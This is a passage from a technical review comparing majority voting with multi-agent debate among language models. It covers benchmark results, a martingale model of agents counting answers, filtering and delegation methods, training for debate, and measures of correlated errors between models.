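
The vote in those experiments used fewer answers than the debates, so the results don't show how the two methods compare when each may use the same number of model calls. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) made that comparison on GSM8K in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They used Du and colleagues' prompts, the same version of GPT-3.5 and three agents, but all 1,319 test problems instead of samples of 100. With a single answer per problem, the model scored 76.7%.

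| Answers written per question | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | No exchange yet |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

Debate with six answers narrowly beat a vote of three but lost to a vote of six. Another exchange brought debate to nine answers but left its score about the same, while a vote of nine scored higher than a vote of six. Voting's lead at nine answers is 5.2 points, with an error of about 1.4 if the scores are treated as independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Its 2.1-point lead at six answers is less certain.

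After a single exchange, debate averaged 83.3% across Du and colleagues' three sets of problems and scored 83.2% in Huang and colleagues' test. The voting results differ more. Voting averaged 77.7% for Du and colleagues, while Huang and colleagues got 85.3% with six answers. Huang and colleagues say the original baseline used only three answers, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, since their own three-answer vote scored 82.5%. Their test set was also more than four times as large.

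Huang and colleagues argue that debate works here mainly as another way of choosing among several answers, in which the models choose instead of a vote count. Their tests of self-correction support this view. When GPT-3.5 reviewed its own answers to GSM8K without help, accuracy went from 75.9% to 75.1% after one review and 74.7% after two. On CommonsenseQA, it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after the first review. They suggest that the wrong options in CommonsenseQA often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them.

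The same method worked well when the experimenters used the answer key to stop the review as soon as an answer was right. GPT-3.5 then improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA. The answer key, which isn't available in practice, kept the model from abandoning right answers and gave it more guesses when it was wrong. Extra guesses help considerably on a question with five options. These results make it less likely that debate's gain comes from agents spotting their own mistakes when they review their answers, though reading another agent's solution can help in ways that rereading one's own does not.

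*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports a similar comparison for small language models. In the debate, three agents answered and then revised twice, giving nine answers in all. The vote used nine separate answers from the same model. Debate gained 3.3 points over a single agent on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA. It had no detectable advantage over the vote on any task, and the vote won by 2.3 points on CommonsenseQA. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, however, Qwen's debates beat a vote of five on CommonsenseQA. The smaller vote may explain part of the difference, but so may the choice of models.

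The transcripts in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* show that debate does repair errors. Same-model teams overturned 42.9% of the wrong majorities among their first answers, and teams of different models overturned 63.7%. A plain vote over the same three answers can't overturn any. But with three agents, a wrong majority may arise by chance, because two runs happen to make an error that the model usually avoids. Drawing six more answers and voting can also correct that kind of error, which may be why debate still fails to beat a larger vote.

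Voting and debate can also have similar average accuracy but succeed on different questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) compares the two on open models with the same compute limit, and reports that debate only slightly beat voting on average. Debate won on some questions and lost on others, and most of these differences cancelled out. A method that could predict which questions debate would win, and use voting for the rest, would be more accurate than either alone.

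### How much depends on the settings

Each debate method has settings such as the number of agents, the number of rounds and the wording of the prompts. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, tried many combinations with GPT-3.5 on seven sets of questions. They plotted accuracy against cost in dollars and number of calls, which helps compare value but does not hold the methods to a strictly equal budget.

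Their comparison included a simplified form of Medprompt, a method for medical questions. This form gives the model worked examples, varies how the question is presented between runs, and combines the answers. No agent reads another's answer, so it belongs with voting.

The table gives each method's median score across its settings, in percent. The median is fairer than the best score, because picking the best of many settings after seeing the results overestimates how well the method works on new questions.

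| Questions | One agent | Self-consistency | Medprompt | Du and colleagues' debate | Liang and colleagues' debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, US medical licensing | 59 | 60 | 63 | 61 | 57 |
| PubMedQA, biomedical research | 70 | 72 | 77 | 71 | 69 |
| MMLU, clinical subjects | 72 | 75 | 73 | 70 | 69 |
| CosmosQA, everyday reading | 43 | 46 | 47 | 39 | 42 |
| Counter-intuitive arithmetic | 50 | 52 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
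| Chess positions | 18 | 21 | 30 | 25 | 29 |

Self-consistency beats both debate methods in four of the six rows, and Medprompt is best or tied for best in four. Debate's best result is on chess, where both methods beat self-consistency by at least four points, though neither beats Medprompt. The self-consistency entry for the seventh set, GPQA (hard science questions), can't be right, because the median is higher than the best score.

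Liang and colleagues had reported a clear gain from their opposed debaters on the arithmetic puzzles. Smit and colleagues used 50 of these puzzles and gave each two answer options, so guessing would score 50%. The best setting of any method reached only 56%. This version of the test can hardly distinguish a good method from a bad one, and it doesn't refute the original result.

A stricter test is to choose the settings on some benchmarks and measure accuracy on another of the same type. When Smit and colleagues did this on the medical sets, every method except Liang and colleagues' debate beat a single agent, and self-consistency and Medprompt scored highest. On the non-medical sets, only self-consistency and Liang and colleagues' debate beat a single agent, so self-consistency was the only method that did so in both groups. This test is relevant to anyone who has a new kind of question and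 no answer key to tune on.

But tuning can improve debate a great deal. Smit and colleagues noticed that Liang and colleagues' opposed debaters often ended with a worse answer than the first agent's initial one, because the second agent was told to disagree even when that answer was right. They then instructed the agents to agree with each other a given percentage of the time. On 376 medical licensing questions, raising this percentage improved the method's accuracy by about 15%. At 90% agreement, it went from the worst method on MedQA to the best, ahead of Medprompt and self-consistency.

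The improvement is large, but Smit and colleagues describe the 376 questions as part of MedQA, so they tuned the setting partly on the questions they then reported results for. The best level of agreement also depended on the task. Strong disagreement worked better on the arithmetic puzzles, where the obvious answer is usually wrong. The setting carried over reasonably well from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but not to Mixtral 8x7B, an open model. A user would therefore need to know in advance whether the first answer is usually right for that kind of question, and to check again after changing models.

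*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) also reports that cooperative debate is more accurate and more robust than adversarial debate. Its cooperative method beat single agents on most datasets and models, while an adversarial one sometimes did worse than single agents when the model was weak.

In a broader test of five debate methods across nine benchmarks and four models, debate still did not reliably beat a single agent reasoning step by step, or self-consistency, even when it used more computation. Teams of different models did significantly better than teams made up of copies of one model. A plain vote can also use different models, so the fair comparison for a mixed debate is a vote by the same models.

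### Other ways of combining answers

Most debates also end in a vote. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, finds that researchers have settled on voting and a few other design choices by convention, without systematically comparing them with alternatives. Choi and colleagues cite one comparison of decision rules in which extra rounds of debate lowered performance.

A stricter rule is to accept an answer only if every agent gives it. If three agents each have a 0.7 chance of being right, independently, and each question has one possible wrong answer, they agree on 37% of questions (0.343 + 0.027) and are right on 93% of those. The group declines to answer the rest, which may suit someone who would rather have no date than a false one. The rule works less well when difficulty varies. With the earlier mixture of easier and harder questions, three agents agree 59%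 of the time and are right on 76% of those questions, compared with 66% for one agent. On the harder questions alone, a unanimous answer is wrong more than nine times out of ten. If agents reach unanimity by talking, their agreement is even weaker evidence, because they no longer answer independently.

Another option is to weight the votes. If agent *i* has weight $w_i$, the group picks the answer $a$ that maximises $\sum_i w_i\mathbb{1}(a_i=a)$, and equal weights give the ordinary vote. Good weights would let one well-informed agent outvote two guessers, but it is hard to find weights that reflect who is right about the question at hand. An obvious source is the model's own estimate of the chance that its answer is true. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, tested this with Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and found that a randomly chosen right answer had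 a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one only 47% of the time, slightly below chance.

Agreement among repeated runs gave a better signal. Sakai and colleagues drew 128 answers to each question from that model and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its most common answer but keeps only part of its voting weight, depending on how consistent it is. If $c_\ell$ of the eight runs chose answer $\ell$, and the group gave $m$ different answers, the measure of inconsistency is

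$$H=\frac{1}{\log 8}\left(-\sum_{\ell}\frac{c_\ell}{8}\log\frac{c_\ell}{8}+\frac{m-1}{16}\right),$$

where the last fraction corrects a bias that arises with so few runs. The group keeps a weight of $1-H$ and passes the rest to groups whose written reasoning resembles its own. A unanimous group keeps everything. One that splits five to three has $H\approx0.35$, so it keeps 0.65 and delegates 0.35. The groups that receive this weight keep part of it and pass on the remainder in the same way, until all of it rests on answers.

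On the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, delegation scored 42.2% and the majority vote 40.7%. On the questions where the groups disagreed substantially, the scores were 30.2% and 28.0%. Delegation alone was right on 366 of these and the vote alone on 185, so the advantage is very unlikely to be luck. Choosing the right answer whenever any of the 16 groups had it would have scored 44.7% on the full set. Delegation achieved a little over a third of that possible improvement over the vote, without an answer key or extra training.

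The comparison somewhat favors delegation, though. The majority vote gave each of the 16 groups one vote and counted ties as wrong. Unlike delegation, it ignored whether a group was unanimous or split five to three. A direct count of all 128 answers would include that information and produce fewer ties, so it might narrow the gap. Sakai and colleagues attribute the whole gain to how much weight each group keeps, and found that adding weights for the quality of the receiving groups didn't help.

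Several other rules for choosing an answer come from earlier work. Ranked voting, in which agents list the options in order of preference, has brought modest gains over counting first choices. Another method asks a model to read all the answers and pick the most coherent, and a third uses a separately trained model to score each one. The last two methods require a model to recognise the better answer, and a coherent answer can still contain a wrong date.

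### Evidence from newer models

Reasoning models, which now include most leading systems, are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Such a model may gain less from another agent's objections if it has already considered them. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) includes a first test of this kind of model, in which ten agents running Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode each read the other nine agents' responses over three rounds. These agents changed between 2.2% and 6.1% of their answers, while models of about the same size without such training changed 42% to 90%.

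Even with so few changes, the share of questions for which at least one agent had the right answer fell from 75.0% to 73.0% during debate. It stayed at 75.0% when each agent reviewed its own work alone. A vote can't recover a right answer that every agent has dropped, so a vote before the debate would have had the right answer available on more questions. The loss is only two percentage points in a preliminary test, and *The Cost of Consensus* calls for larger samples and more reasoning models.

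Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, also conclude from recent work that plain debate often does worse than a majority vote, even though it uses more compute. They attribute the worse results to agents starting from similar views and having no reliable way to convey their confidence.

The evidence comparing voting with debate at equal compute still comes from small or older models. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, and *Beyond Symmetric Agents* used small models, so their results may not hold for the largest reasoning models of 2026. Many of the older test questions are also too easy for those models, because voting and debate can add little when a model gets nearly every school mathematics problem right. A more informative test would give both methods the same amount of compute on factual questions that the model still gets wrong, and would record how often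 its most common answer is correct.

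## What reading other agents' answers adds

Choi and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain why their debates rarely beat a vote. In the model, agents only count one another's answers. They prove that, under certain conditions, this leaves an agent's chance of being right unchanged on average. Real agents also read the reasoning behind each answer, so the proof applies to them only if that reasoning makes little difference.

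### Agents that count answers

In the model, an agent has a count for each possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total. Choi and colleagues call the right answer's share the agent's belief. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one has a belief of 3/5 = 0.6. Each answer the agent reads adds one to that answer's count.

Suppose this agent reads five answers from agents that also have a belief of 0.6. If all five are right, its counts become 8 and 2, and its belief rises to 0.8. If only one is right, the counts become 4 and 6, and its belief falls to 0.4.

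| Right answers among the five | Probability | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 |

The new belief is still exactly 0.6 on average, because five such agents are expected to give three right answers and two wrong ones, and adding these to counts of 3 and 2 doesn't change the proportion. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game, is called a martingale.

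For the general result, let $b_t$ be an agent's belief after $t$ exchanges, and let $m_t$ be the average belief of the group whose answers it reads, which in this model includes the agent itself. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[b_{t+1}\mid\text{counts after } t\right]=b_t\quad\text{if}\quad m_t=b_t.$$

The condition is that the group's average belief equals the agent's own. It holds for copies of one language model that all read each other's answers, because they start with the same counts and add the same answers. It also holds for an agent that only rereads its own answers, so the mathematical model predicts that an agent's average accuracy will be the same under debate and solitary revision.

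The condition can fail when agents read only some of the other agents' answers. Choi and colleagues describe four agents in a ring, each reading its own answer and those of its two neighbours. All four start with a belief of 0.5 in the correct answer, but only one answers correctly. The agent opposite it reads no correct answer and drops to 0.2, while the other three drop to 0.4. The next exchange should raise the lowest agent's belief to 0.25 on average, but its two neighbours should lose 0.025 each, so the team's average stays at 0.35.

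A team can gain on average if the agents whose beliefs are hardest to change are also the most likely to be right. Suppose one agent has counts of 18 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one (belief 0.9), another has counts of 1 and 1 (belief 0.5), and each reads both answers. On average, the first agent's belief falls to 0.88 and the second's rises to 0.60, so the mean of the two rises from 0.70 to 0.74. If the first agent favors the wrong answer instead, with counts of 2 and 18, the mean falls from 0.30 to 0.26.

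The theorem is about single agents, but teams usually answer by vote. In the example with five agents at 0.6, a vote before the exchange is right 68.3% of the time. Afterwards, all five agents share one of the new beliefs in the table, and a vote on their next answers is right 66.7% of the time on average. On a question where the belief is 0.4, the exchange raises the vote's accuracy from 31.7% to 33.3%. Once the agents have read the same answers, chance variation in those answers affects them all in the same way, so the vote combines less independent information. The model therefore predicts that debate does slightly worse than a vote without debate on questions where voting helps, and slightly better where voting hurts.

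### Accuracy from round to round

Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of five agents over five rounds and describe it as essentially flat. For Qwen2.5-7B, this is true of most tasks. Accuracy stayed at about 80% on professional medicine and rose from 82.3% to 83.4% on CommonsenseQA, but it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. In a more direct test on formal logic with sparse communication, they ran the same round five times and compared average accuracy before and after it. Accuracy changed by at most 2.3 points in six such comparisons, three with Qwen and three with Llama.

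However, these five-round series seem to begin after the first exchange, where the largest change happened. Qwen's arithmetic series starts at 54.0%, while a single agent answering alone scored 81.4%. On GSM8K, the figures are 77.4% and 87.1%. On the other five tasks, all multiple choice, the series start within two points of the single agent's score. Reading other agents' answers therefore made little difference on multiple-choice questions, at least at first, but greatly reduced accuracy on calculations, a drop inconsistent with a martingale.

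Some of the lost answers may have been unfinished, since each response had a limit of 512 tokens. *The Cost of Consensus* reports that, with a limit of 350 tokens, debating agents running Ministral-3-8B wrote such long replies to hard multiple-choice questions that 82% of their last answers were unreadable. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens increased the team's score from 40.7% to 62.0%.

Whether debate or voting scores higher can depend on how a program extracts the answers. When Choi and colleagues scored Qwen on GSM8K with the extraction method from Du and colleagues, debate got 75.3% and voting got 67.0%. When they told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, debate got 88.7% and voting got 94.0%. They suspect that part of debate's gain in earlier papers came from extraction errors. An agent that restates its answer may put it in a form the program can read, which would look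 like an improvement in accuracy.

GPT-4's results were closer to the prediction. One exchange among three GPT-4 agents changed the team's score by at most one point on any of arithmetic, CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag or HH-RLHF.

### What the arguments contribute

The model gives a careful proof and a blind guess the same weight. In the Tarn Bridge example, every agent would add two to its count for 1927 and one for 1931, whether or not the first agent explained that construction took four years. Defenders of debate argue that it works because of such explanations. In Du and colleagues' experiments, debate scored lower on GSM8K and MMLU when agents exchanged only final answers. This supports the defenders, because agents that merely counted answers would have scored the same either way.

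Arguments could help if those for right answers were more convincing than those for wrong ones. In the earlier example, if each right answer added two to the count and each wrong answer added one, the average belief would rise from 0.60 to 0.68. But if wrong answers were more convincing, so that each added two and each right answer added one, the average belief would fall to 0.51.

*The Cost of Consensus* tests whether the content of other agents' messages helps. Ten copies of a model each answer a question and then revise their answers twice. In the debate condition, each agent reads the other nine agents' answers and short reasons. In solitary revision, each agent sees only its own previous answer. In a third condition, agents read solutions to unrelated problems, which lengthen the prompt without adding information about the question. In every condition, the team's answer is the most common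 one after the last revision.

The questions come from two sets, neither of which mainly tests recall of facts. GSM-Hard contains school mathematics problems with the numbers replaced by larger, less common ones. MMLU-Hard covers college physics, college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and professional accounting.

The table gives scores in percent. The last two columns describe the final exchange of the debate. Corruption is the share of right answers that agents abandoned, and correction is the share of wrong answers that they fixed.

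| Questions and model | One agent | Debate | Unrelated messages | Solitary revision | Corruption | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 6.9 | 18.8 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 70.0 | 10.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 10.9 | 8.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 12.9 | 18.9 |
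| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 14.8 | 17.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 21.4 | 15.8 |

In every row, agents that revised alone did better than agents that debated, although both of Llama's gaps could be due to chance. On GSM-Hard, Qwen agents even did better after reading solutions to other problems than after reading solutions to the problem they were solving. *The Cost of Consensus* notes that the unrelated solutions weren't pure noise, since they may have supplied useful patterns of calculation, but the relevant solutions should have supplied those patterns too.

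The first row uses 1,017 problems and the others use 100 questions each, and every experiment was run three times. The result for Qwen on MMLU-Hard also depends on the temperature. Solitary revision scored 66.7% at 0.4 but 60.0% at 0.7, where debate scored 61.7%. The difference between the two at 0.7 was well within chance, so it's safer to conclude that the messages didn't help Qwen on these questions than that they hurt.

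These results also show that comparing debate only with a vote on the first answers can be misleading. In Qwen's first round on GSM-Hard, at least one of the ten agents had the right answer on 39.7% of the problems, so no vote on those answers could have scored higher. Debate scored 58.8%, at least 19 points more than any such vote. But the score improved just as much when agents revised alone or read unrelated messages, so the gain came from trying again, not from what the other agents wrote. A second attempt may have been unusually helpful because the first prompt asked for no more than four lines of reasoning.

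### Corrections and corruptions

The correction rate is a share of wrong answers and the corruption rate is a share of right ones, so comparing them directly can mislead. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen's correction rate was 18.9% and its corruption rate was 12.9%. About 60% of the agents' answers were right, so out of 100 answers, agents would correct about 7.6 of the 40 wrong ones and abandon about 7.7 of the 60 right ones, leaving almost no net change. *The Cost of Consensus* instead interprets the rates as a net benefit to individual agents that the final vote then wasted.

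Llama's losses and corrections on the same questions were also nearly even, at 9.4 and 8.8 per 100 answers. Its corruption rate (21.4%) was higher than its correction rate (15.8%), but only about 44% of its answers were right to begin with, so there were fewer to corrupt than to correct. A martingale predicts this kind of balance. Agents can therefore change their answers often in both directions without becoming more accurate as a group.

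The prediction fails on GSM-Hard. With Qwen, debating agents changed clearly more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, but revising alone brought a similar improvement. Debating agents abandoned 6.9% of their right answers and agents revising alone abandoned 6.2%, so reading other agents' messages probably caused little of the loss.

With Ministral, reading other agents' work greatly reduced accuracy. A vote on the agents' first answers scored 27.7%, while their answers after debate scored 20.7%. In 100 of 300 trials, agents reached the right answer when they revised alone but not when they debated, while the reverse happened in only 17. In 56 of those 100 trials, more than half of the agents had been right before the debate.

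However, these experiments tested arguments only in a limited way. Each message contained an answer, a confidence score and at most 140 tokens of reasoning, so it might omit the step where a longer solution went wrong. Short explanations from copies of the same small model added little or nothing, but a complete proof might still help, as might an argument from a model with information the reading agent lacks.

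There were two exceptions, each based on only 100 questions per task. On MMLU-Hard, ten agents running Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode scored 86% by voting on their first answers, 87% after revising alone and 90% after debate. On GSM-Hard, the same agents scored one point lower after debate than in their first vote. A mixed team of Llama and Ministral agents scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard after debate and 50.0% after revising alone, but on MMLU-Hard it scored only 48.0% after debate and 54.5% after revising alone.

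### Giving right answers more weight

Debate can improve on a majority vote only if right answers spread more easily than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tested two rules that use the majority answer as a guide to which answers are right. Under the first, an agent whose answer matches the previous round's majority keeps it. Under the second, an agent adopts the majority answer with 30% probability and otherwise writes a new response. With Qwen2.5-7B, two rounds and every agent reading all the others' answers, both rules averaged about 76.3% on the seven benchmarks, roughly three points above ordinary debate. A vote without debate averaged 76.9%, and neither rule beat voting in any setting they report.

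The shortfall came from arithmetic and GSM8K. On the other five benchmarks, the rule that keeps majority answers scored about a point higher on average than the vote. Both rules make a debate behave more like a vote, so they share voting's main weakness and help a wrong answer spread when the majority holds it.

Choi and colleagues also ran a version that uses the answer key to keep any right answer an agent gives fixed for the rest of the debate. In the best setting, this version averaged 83.6%, 6.7 points above the vote. They describe it as an upper bound on the benefit of favouring right answers.

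But using the answer key also locks in lucky guesses, so this score overstates what agents could achieve without it. An agent that guesses at random from four options is right 25% of the time. If it guesses again in each of five more rounds, and the program freezes its first right answer, it ends up right $1-0.75^6\approx 82\%$ of the time without learning anything. On HH-RLHF, where agents choose between two chatbot replies, a single Qwen agent scored 47.7% and the frozen version reached 66.0%. Using an answer key inflated scores in Huang and colleagues' tests of self-correction for the same reason.

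Zhu and colleagues change both the answers a debate starts from and the way agents respond to them. Before the debate, their method picks varied answers from a pool of candidates, which makes it more likely that at least one is right. If each candidate independently has a one-in-ten chance of being right, a group of five contains a right answer 41% of the time and a pool of twenty 88%. But choosing for variety over-represents rare answers, so the set no longer reflects how often the model gave each one, and the agents must recognise the right answer for themselves. Zhu and colleagues prove that choosing varied answers improves a debate's starting point without changing what happens afterwards.

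Zhu and colleagues have their agents state how confident they are in their answers, and the other agents take this into account when they revise. In the count model, a confident answer adds more to the count than a hesitant one. They prove that belief in the right answer then tends to rise from round to round. The proof assumes that confidence is calibrated, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

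Small models don't provide such confidence scores on their own. In *The Cost of Consensus*, agents rated their confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer. Before the agents read each other's answers, Qwen's average was 99.1 for right answers and 97.6 for wrong ones, and Llama's was 90.5 and 88.9. Weighting answers by these scores would be almost the same as counting them equally. The method therefore depends on how well it calibrates the scores before agents use them.

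Zhu and colleagues report that their methods consistently beat both ordinary debate and a majority vote on six sets of reasoning questions, which is more than Choi and colleagues' majority rules achieved. However, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hear Both Sides* that sampling extra candidates takes more compute. A comparison with equal compute would let the majority vote use those extra candidates too.

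### Passing on only the answers that differ

Nguyen and colleagues' method controls which messages agents read. After each round, another language model selects the responses that disagree most with one another and with the majority. The program passes these to the agents word for word, along with the previous vote and a score for how uncertain the model was about each answer.

In one arithmetic example, two agents answer 117 and a third gives the right answer, 124. In an ordinary debate, the group settles on 117. With the filter, the agents that answered 117 no longer read that answer from each other, so they give more attention to 124, and the group settles on it. The filter would also draw more attention to a wrong answer that differed from a correct majority, so it still relies on agents being able to tell which answer is better.

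Nguyen and colleagues tested teams of four agents on arithmetic, GSM8K, professional medicine, formal logic, CommonsenseQA and HH-RLHF. The table shows average accuracy in percent when every agent can read all the others' answers.

| Model | Vote | Ordinary debate | Filtered debate | Lead over the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9 | 52.9 | 55.9 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4 | 54.3 | 64.0 | 2.6 |
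| Falcon3-7B | 73.3 | 72.2 | 74.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 68.5 | 68.9 | 71.1 | 2.6 |

Filtered debate beats the vote with all four models, but the comparison favours it in two ways. The vote uses four answers, while the four debating agents write twelve because each revises twice, and the filter needs further model calls. Nguyen and colleagues also report the better of the two rounds for each debate method, while the vote has only one result.

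The largest lead, 5.9 points with Qwen2.5-1.5B, is also the least secure. A vote on first answers can't depend on which agents read each other's answers, yet this model's vote on GSM8K scored 49.4% in these experiments and 60.4% in a second set with sparse communication. The vote's average over all six benchmarks rose to 52.4% in the second set, which would reduce the lead to 3.4 points.

The filter itself also probably doesn't produce most of the gain. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, it passed on an average of 3.7 of the four messages on arithmetic and 3.8 on formal logic, so agents usually read everything. Nguyen and colleagues also tried a filter that keeps similar answers instead of differing ones. In three of four comparisons, it achieved more than three-quarters of the original filter's improvement over ordinary debate. The exception was arithmetic with Qwen2.5-1.5B, where keeping similar answers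 raised the score from 63.7% to 68.0% and keeping differing ones raised it to 74.7%.

Their theoretical argument for the filter treats answers as estimates of a number. If $N$ estimates have the same correlation $\rho$ with one another, they are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, so eight estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8. This explains why repeated answers add little information, but leaving them out doesn't create any. The benefit has to come from agents making better use of the messages that remain.

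Filtered debate looks most useful for calculation. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, it beat the vote by 14.8 points on arithmetic and 12.1 on GSM8K. On professional medicine, the benchmark here that depends most on specialist knowledge, its lead ranged from 0.1 to 1.5 points across the four models. With sparse communication, Llama scored 74.6% on medicine with the vote and 72.2% with filtered debate.

Estornell and Liu had already proposed selecting messages for diversity in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024). *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) summarises their argument about echo chambers, in which agents with a shared misconception form a wrong majority that can suppress a correct minority. In the count model, five agents with a belief of 0.3 start with a wrong majority 84% of the time, but each agent's belief stays at 0.3 on average. The correct minority loses ground on average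 only if agents give the majority more weight than its numbers justify.

Besides pruning messages for diversity, Estornell and Liu propose refuting misunderstandings during the debate. A refutation could correct an error that most of the agents share, which a vote on their first answers can't do. But Nguyen and colleagues also cite this work for the finding that simple voting can perform about as well as debate, so improving on ordinary debate wouldn't be enough to show that these changes beat a vote.

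### Training agents to debate

The methods above change what agents read or how they respond without changing the models themselves. Training could instead teach a model to keep a right answer under challenge and give up a wrong one. Developers would need the answer key only during training, whereas the version of debate that freezes right answers requires it during testing.

ACC-Debate, by Estornell and colleagues, trains models to debate, with one agent answering and another criticising. *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* credits it with gains on benchmarks. The training might also improve the models' first answers, so to show that the debate itself helps, trained debaters would need to beat equally trained models that vote without debating.

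*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to teams of reasoning models with the same architecture. It uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question and rewards each one by how it compares with the others. This avoids training a separate model to estimate how good each answer is.

Debate can also supply training data for a model that will later answer alone. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) trains models to prefer the answer that wins the vote at the end of a debate, and compares this with training on the winner of a vote without debate. With direct preference optimization, which teaches a model from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, training on debate did better in all eight setups. It also did better than a GRPO-trained version of the no-debate method in six setups,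 and the differences in the other two were within the variation between runs.

This is some of the better evidence that an exchange can add information a first vote lacks, though it compares training methods rather than debate and voting on the same question. The training also rewards agreement whether or not the answer is true, so if most agents end a debate with the same wrong date, the model will become more likely to give that date when it answers alone.

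## Shared errors and the choice of models

Copies of one model share the errors it has learned, and neither voting nor debate among the copies reliably removes those errors. Different models should do better if they make different mistakes. The improvement depends on how often they fail on the same questions and, when they do, how often they give the same wrong answer.

Suppose models from three developers answer the question about the Tarn Bridge, and all three learned the wrong date, 1927, from the same web page. The vote returns 1927, just as it would with three copies of one model.

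Checking has the same weakness. Suppose one model gets 30 of 100 four-option questions wrong, and a second model checks it by answering every question itself and objecting wherever the answers differ. If the checker is also wrong 30% of the time, and its errors are independent of the first model's, it will get about 9 of those 30 questions wrong. It will pick the same wrong option as the first model on about 3 of them, and so miss about 3 of the 30 errors. If the models' errors overlap more, so that the checker gets half of the 30 wrong and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it will miss 9.

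### Measures of shared error

The simplest measure is the correlation of correctness. Each model gets a 1 for every question it answers correctly and a 0 for every other question, and the correlation $r$ between two such lists shows how far the models succeed and fail together. If their error rates are $q_1$ and $q_2$, the share of questions that both get wrong is

$$q_1q_2+r\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)\,q_2(1-q_2)}.$$

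*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculations, such as the interest on a deposit or a person's body mass index. The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.38 to 0.65. The highest was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 (45.2% correct) and DeepSeek V3.2 (52.0% correct). At that correlation, both models fail on about 42% of the problems, compared with about 26% if their errors were unrelated.

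But two models that both get a problem wrong may still give different answers. One problem was to calculate what $50,000 grows to in 18 months at 5% a year, compounded weekly. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 gave the right answer, $53,892.27. The other three models gave three different answers, each off by less than $17, so a plurality vote among the five would have chosen the right answer with only two votes.

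Multiple-choice tests allow a more direct measure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used data from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. On Stanford's HELM, where 71 models answered 14,042 MMLU questions, pairs agreed on 60% of their shared errors on average. Choosing at random among three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

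Random choice is a low baseline, though. Exam writers include wrong options that look right, and even unrelated models may choose the same ones. If every mistaken model has a 70% chance of choosing one wrong option, 20% of choosing another and 10% of choosing the third, two independent models that are both wrong will choose the same option 54% of the time. The 60% on HELM may therefore come as much from plausible wrong options as from similar training. The cause makes no difference to a vote, because the wrong answers concentrate on one option either way.

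Overall agreement is harder to interpret, since accurate models agree often simply by being right. An older measure called error consistency corrects for this. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the share expected if their errors were unrelated. With accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$,

$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2).$$

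Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy match on 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, then $k=0.5$.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that error consistency counts two different wrong answers as a match. Their own measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), keeps the first formula but changes both quantities in it. If model $i$ gives option $o$ the probability $p_i(o)$, the observed agreement on a question is $\sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$, averaged over all questions. For questions with $K$ options, the agreement expected by chance is

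$$\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{K-1},$$

where $\bar p_i$ is the average probability that model $i$ gives to the right option. CAPA is 0 when two models agree as often as unrelated models of their accuracy would, and negative when they agree less often.

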